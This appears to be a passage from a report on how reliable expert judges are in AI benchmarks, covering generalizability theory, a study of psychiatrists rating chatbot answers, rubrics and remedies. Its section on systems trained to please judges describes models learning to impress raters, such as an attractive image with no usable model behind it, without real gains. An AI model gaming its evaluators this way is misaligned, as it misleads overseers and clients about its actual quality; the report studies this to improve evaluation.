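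Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the general method in 1972. Their generalizability theory replaces the single error term of older test theory with one for each source of variation, such as judges and tasks. Researchers first estimate the size of each source from a trial in which several judges grade the same tasks, and then calculate how precise other designs would be. In the form given by *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, adapted here to an AI system's score, the error variance is

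$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_J}{n_J} + \frac{\sigma^2_T}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{n_J n_T}$$

The number of judges is $n_J$ and the number of tasks is $n_T$. The standard deviation $\sigma_J$ measures how much judges differ in their liking for the system, $\sigma_T$ measures how much the system's performance varies from task to task, and $\sigma_R$ measures all other variation, including occasion noise. The first term shrinks only when more judges are added.

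The table uses invented values of 10, 30 and 40 points for the three standard deviations and a budget of 1,000 verdicts.

| Judges | Tasks per judge | Tasks in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 200 | 2.8 |

When every judge grades every task, the best ratio of judges to tasks is $\sigma^2_J/\sigma^2_T$, which here is one judge for every nine tasks. If five judges each graded 2,000 tasks, their 10,000 verdicts would still leave an error of 4.5 points, which ten judges can achieve with 1,000 verdicts in total.

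The last row is much better because the judges no longer all grade the same tasks. Each of the 200 tasks gets five verdicts, but the five judges vary from task to task and come from a pool of 50. Some judges are harsher than others, so every judge must see both sides of the comparison, such as AI and human work on the same brief. Otherwise a system may score well just because it drew lenient judges. Recruiting and training 50 designers also costs more than recruiting and training five, even if the total number of judgments is the same.

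Adding tasks may improve an evaluation more than adding judges, or the reverse, depending on how much scores actually vary with each. In practical tests of people, scores depend heavily on which tasks a person gets, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, so such tests need many tasks. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* instead recommends more ratings per item as an efficient way to get significant results. It used data on questions about which people differ a lot, such as whether a text is toxic.

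Reliability estimates from one benchmark also can't simply be carried over to another. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) cites an older study in which essay scores on the same provincial exam were less reliable for students writing in a second language than for native speakers. Similarly, rating variances measured on the crude AI work of 2025 may be a poor guide to those for work from late 2026.

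### Three psychiatrists and a chatbot

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings in mental health, where mistakes could be fatal, whereas a wrong verdict in design usually only loses money. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored the answers alone on eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions, without knowing which model had written each answer.

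| Quality rated | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Reliability of all three averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Usefulness of next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The three least reliable scales are those most directly about safety. The psychiatrists also agreed least on the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation between their scores was about 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, though in their own figures disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations. The difference between suicide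 and ADHD is statistically significant but not large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of good care. Psychiatrist A first checked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied with most answers that would not. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. C stressed that the models have no information about a user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores overall.

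The clearest disagreement was over boundaries. C gave a high mark only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, while A was satisfied if it didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. As a result, C gave 92% of the answers a 2, while A gave them 3s, 4s and 5s. With a pass mark of 3, A would have passed every answer and C would have failed more than nine in ten. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that reflects no expert's judgment.

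The evidence that the disagreement was principled is good for boundaries but weaker elsewhere. Each of the three psychiatrists was the only representative of their outlook, so differences between schools of thought can't be separated from differences between individuals. Nobody rated an answer twice, so the amount of occasion noise is unknown. The interviews came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have described their habits as more coherent than they were.

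A wide gap in severity between raters is a simpler explanation for the Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that one psychiatrist scored high where others scored low. Such a gap is enough to push alpha below zero, as it did for the product proposals that Huang and colleagues studied. Psychiatrist C gave nearly every answer the same score. When A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, hardly more often than C gave a 2 in general.

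The paper is also unclear about whether a high score on the harm scales means more danger or less. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores (4.73 and 4.78) to mean that C saw the most danger, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. Yet their description of the method says that 5 is the best score on every scale. If that is right, C saw the least danger, and C's outlook was less consistent than they suggest.

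### What carries over to design

Individual psychiatrists were about as reliable as individual graphic designers, or somewhat less so. They also had trouble separating criteria. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, more strongly than usability and visual appeal did in Hopkins and colleagues' benchmark. Designers also seem to have their own outlooks, such as a preference for sparse or dense screens, that training on a rubric wouldn't remove.

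The boundaries dispute suggests a way to handle such differences. Anyone can check whether an answer includes a reminder that it comes from an AI, but the organisation running the test could decide beforehand, as a matter of policy, whether one should be included. A design team could likewise set rules for accent colours or the number of options on a screen, instead of leaving each judge to apply their own.

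When experts disagree about a design, a company can offer clients both a sparse version and a dense one and let them choose. But someone in a crisis gets one answer, which either helps or doesn't, even if no rater can tell which. For a safety claim, the strictest expert's score may therefore be more useful than the average, although the result then depends on one person. The psychiatrists agreed least when the stakes were highest, but there is no evidence yet that designers do the same.

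### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish how the votes split, since the organisers already have these figures. Readers could then tell whether a score of 60% came from unanimous panels or from a series of two-to-one decisions. Anonymous identifiers for the judges would let others estimate how severe each judge is and how large the panel error is, but *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* notes that public benchmarks often leave them out. Missing details are a common problem. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch AI reviewed in October 2026, one passed, three were flawed and four had published too little for a verdict.

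Hidden repeats take more expert time, but they are the only direct way to measure occasion noise. In GDPval, repeating 100 of the 1,980 comparisons for one model would add about 5% to the grading work, or something over 100 hours. If experts repeated their own verdict 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show whether occasion noise is a small part of the disagreement or most of it. The repeats would have to come weeks later, because experts would otherwise remember a document that took an hour to examine.

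Organisers can also score checkable qualities separately from matters of taste. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in AA-Briefcase, which combines a pass rate on a rubric with ratings for analysis and presentation. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led overall, while Claude Opus 4.8 was tied for the lead on presentation. Splitting the score only helps if judges can rate each part independently, which the psychiatrists and designers mostly could not do. Having one group check the requirements and another judge the appearance would keep the scores separate, but organisers would have to pay two panels.

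Expert-written rubrics can make judges more consistent. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested AI agents on 33 tasks of turning a design file into a working website. Four experienced front-end engineers wrote instructions for the agents and matching rubrics for scoring them. The rubrics cover things a judge can check in the record of the agent's work, such as whether it created a file of colours and other reusable settings before building the page components. On the same 92 runs, average agreement between judges was a kappa of 0.60 with the engineers' rubrics, compared with 0.46 with rubrics written by a language model.

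But those judges were three AI models, so the improvement may not extend to human experts. The psychiatrists also had detailed rubrics and still disagreed. A rule about the order of work also measures how closely an agent follows prescribed steps. An agent could lose marks for building an excellent site in an unusual order, or follow every step and still produce something ugly. Gupta and Chandwani compared their results with human preferences and found the same main division between the agents. This partly supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that a good process score means a good website.

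Statistical models of individual judges, such as judge response theory, need many verdicts per judge and usually treat unusual taste as unreliability. Jafari and colleagues prefer to keep the disagreement and learn from it. A benchmark could then report what share of a model's work would satisfy each type of judge, such as those who want sparse screens or dense ones. These shares are more informative than an average, but organisers would need enough judges of each type to know that the types are real.

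### Systems trained to please judges

A panel that judged last year's models fairly may be poor at judging models trained to win its approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even a little random noise in the preferences made the second model much worse. Unlike noise, a bias that the judges share is consistent, so the second model can easily learn it.

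In the earlier example of a panel swayed by fashion, clients' needs accounted for a third of the variance in the judges' shared opinion and fashion for the rest. If the two parts are independent and have roughly bell-shaped distributions, picking the works with the highest scores improves each part in proportion to its variance, so only a third of the gain in score is a gain for the client. Training can do worse than selection because an AI model may discover ways to impress judges that were absent from the work used to test the panel, such as an attractive picture with no usable 3D model behind it.

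The same experts can supply both a model's training data and the ratings used to test it. Contra Labs sells creative professionals' judgments for both purposes, and Gupta and Chandwani released their experts' preferences for evaluation and further training. A model trained on those preferences would probably do better with those experts even if its websites had not improved. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra specifically for professional settings and that the model has better visual judgment than its predecessors. The improvement may well be real, but a panel with the same tastes as the people who guided the training could not distinguish it from a closer match to those tastes.

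The bias most affects claims about how fast AI is improving, because it can grow with each round of training and look like steady progress. Organisers can reduce the risk by recruiting judges who did not help produce training data and replacing some of them each year. They can also watch for scores that rise while an independent measure, such as the number of corrections clients request, stays flat.

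### Noisy verdicts and the alternatives

Expert verdicts may be unreliable and still be the best evidence available. Patwardhan and colleagues chose them for GDPval because the tasks are too complex to grade automatically with confidence. Epoch AI calls subjective evaluation on realistic tasks an underrated method, since existing benchmarks all seem to share the same bottlenecks. Replacing people with AI graders doesn't necessarily make ratings more reliable. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, AI raters varied less than human ones, but with two raters and two tasks their reliability was 0.71, compared with 0.81 for people.

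Noisy expert verdicts can still support claims about AI capability, particularly when differences are large. Noise can't plausibly explain the rise on GDPval from about 48% to 85% in less than a year. But these verdicts don't justify publishing a two-point lead without a margin of error, or treating a few failed tasks as proof that a model is harmless.

For some of the most dangerous abilities, researchers also have better measures than expert ratings. OpenAI reports that experts got GPT-6 Astra to break into a browser using previously unknown vulnerabilities. The experts' taste hardly matters here, because an exploit either works or fails. Researchers can measure persuasion on the people a model tries to persuade, instead of relying on expert opinion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 10,101 participants in the United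 States, the United Kingdom and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. Google DeepMind (2026) uses such evaluations to test its models for harmful manipulation, and its safety framework now includes an exploratory threshold for this risk.

An expert who rates a transcript for persuasiveness has to guess how the people a model might manipulate would react. A study with ten thousand participants can observe the reactions of a sample of those people, though it costs far more than a panel of five experts and has to be repeated for the next model. Designers who judge whether an advertisement will appeal to its audience also have to guess, and a live campaign can test that guess.
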